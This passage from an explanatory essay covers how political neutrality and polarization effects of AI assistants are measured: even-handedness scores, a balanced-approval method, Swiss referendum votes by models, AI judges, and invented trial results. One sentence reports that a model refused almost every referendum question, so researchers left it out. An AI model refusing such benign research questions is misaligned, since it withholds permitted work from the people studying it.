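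An assistant could score 100 per cent for even-handedness and still polarize the neighbours. If it wrote the club member a strong case against permits and the campaigner an equally strong case for them, it would treat both fairly, but they would read opposite arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness in the 2025 test, but only 46 per cent of its answers acknowledged opposing views. The second figure is more relevant to polarization between groups, although the test gives credit for any caveat or sign of uncertainty as well as for the other side's best argument.

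These scores also don't cover what a community builds on top of the model. Anthropic says developers who use its programming interface can configure Claude to reflect their own values, so the club's assistant could run on a very even-handed model and still never mention the case for permits.

### Balanced approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (May 2026) criticizes the companies' tests because they consider only American liberal and conservative slant, leave out human judgement, and do not rigorously define terms such as "balance". It also calls the companies' methods opaque, but this is less fair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions.

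In the alternative, people on both sides of an issue rate how much they approve of each answer, and the researchers convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They then exclude any answer if another one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average ratings.

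The study applied this to 20 issues, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Besides the models' default answers, GPT-5.4 wrote answers from each side's perspective and a balanced version with one paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval across all issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
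| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Grok's default answers were as balanced as the two-paragraph ones, but both sides liked them less, which is why the definition excludes an answer when both sides prefer another. The two-paragraph version was the most neutral on 60 per cent of issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10 per cent lower than their approval of an answer written for their own side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent, so a one-sided assistant would be especially tempting to them on that issue.

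Researchers could adapt this method to tuned assistants by showing campaigners the answers that club members receive, and vice versa. It would work for any two groups willing to rate answers and wouldn't need a left–right scale. But approval ratings don't measure an answer's accuracy or its effect on people's opinions. Some participants disapproved of balanced answers simply because they included the other side.

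### How much depends on the instrument

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, measured the same models in two ways. For the first, Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. For the second, nine leading models received official information about 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and had to vote yes or no on each. Barmettler left one of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of the main analysis because it refused almost every time.

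On the questionnaire, the eight remaining models mostly agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. In the referendums, they usually agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower in the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned in the referendums.

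Part of this shift may come from the format, since the questionnaire offered four answers and the referendums only two. The models could also have learned the referendum results in training, which would pull them towards the parties that tend to win. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums. The study is therefore better evidence of a discrepancy between the two instruments than of real centrism in the models.

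Grok voted no in 94 per cent of the referendums and Mistral in 83 per cent, at similar rates on progressive and conservative proposals, so a set of questions in which most of the proposed changes were progressive would make both models look conservative. Mistral gave the same vote in all four national languages only half the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-5.4. Testing only in English could therefore miss most of the difference in what communities that speak different languages read.

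An auditor studying the club and the campaign should therefore use at least two instruments, such as real local proposals and general questions about gun rights, and choose them all before seeing any results. If only one shows a difference between the groups, the difference may depend on how the auditor asked.

### When AI judges the answers

Most of these tests use language models as judges, because human raters are slow and expensive. Polarization Research Lab relied on thousands of human raters, and companies release new versions too often to repeat that every time. AI judges also tend to agree with each other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92 per cent of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 per cent of the time, on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time.

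High agreement between judges means less when most pairs of answers pass. Two judges who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would still agree 82 per cent of the time. Judges can also agree because they share a blind spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a blind spot that the judges did not share. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

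A constant bias in the judge cancels out in comparisons between groups. If a judge scores every answer half a point too far to the left, the difference between the club's answers and the campaign's stays the same. The bias does not cancel out if the judge treats the groups' answers differently, for example by reading talk of "liberty" as slanted but talk of "safety" as neutral. Researchers can have club members and campaigners rate a few hundred of the answers the judge scored, then check whether the judge's errors differ between the two groups' answers. They can also plant answers whose slant they know. As the Princeton researchers did, they should use judges from more than one company and hide from them how each answer was produced.

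### Warning, reassurance or no verdict

Before the randomized test begins, its organizers should decide how large an effect would worry them. Suppose they choose 0.1 standard deviations for the gap in opinion and 1 degree for the feeling-thermometer difference. The table shows three invented sets of results after six months, each comparing tuned with untuned assistants. Brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, assuming a standard deviation of 25 degrees for the thermometer difference.

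| Reading | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per cell | 3,140 | 3,140 | 400 |
| Increase in the excess difference between groups' answers | 0.6 points | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Answers with the other side's best argument | 30 points fewer | 30 points fewer | 30 points fewer |
| Change in the gap, in standard deviations | +0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) | +0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) | +0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25) |
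| Change in the thermometer difference, in degrees | +2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.6) | +0.5 (−2.0 to 3.0) |
| Verdict | Warning | Reassurance | No verdict |

Auditing the answers could not distinguish these trials. Trial A is a warning because tuning clearly widened the gap and increased hostility. Trial B is reassuring because both intervals end below the limits the organizers set. A study with 3,140 people per cell has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a change of 0.1 in the gap if the true effect is zero. Trial C also found no significant effect, but its intervals include changes large enough to worry about, so it is not evidence of safety.

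Trial B would be less reassuring if opinions within each group had become more uniform. The indicators could also conflict. For example, the gap could widen by 0.15 while each side felt 2 degrees warmer towards the other. Whether that counts as harm depends on values, and the communities involved should help decide.

Even a clear result applies only to the assistants in the trial. If the next version's answers differed by 1.2 points between the groups instead of 0.6, or the sorting score rose from 10 to 25 per cent, researchers would need to repeat Trial B.
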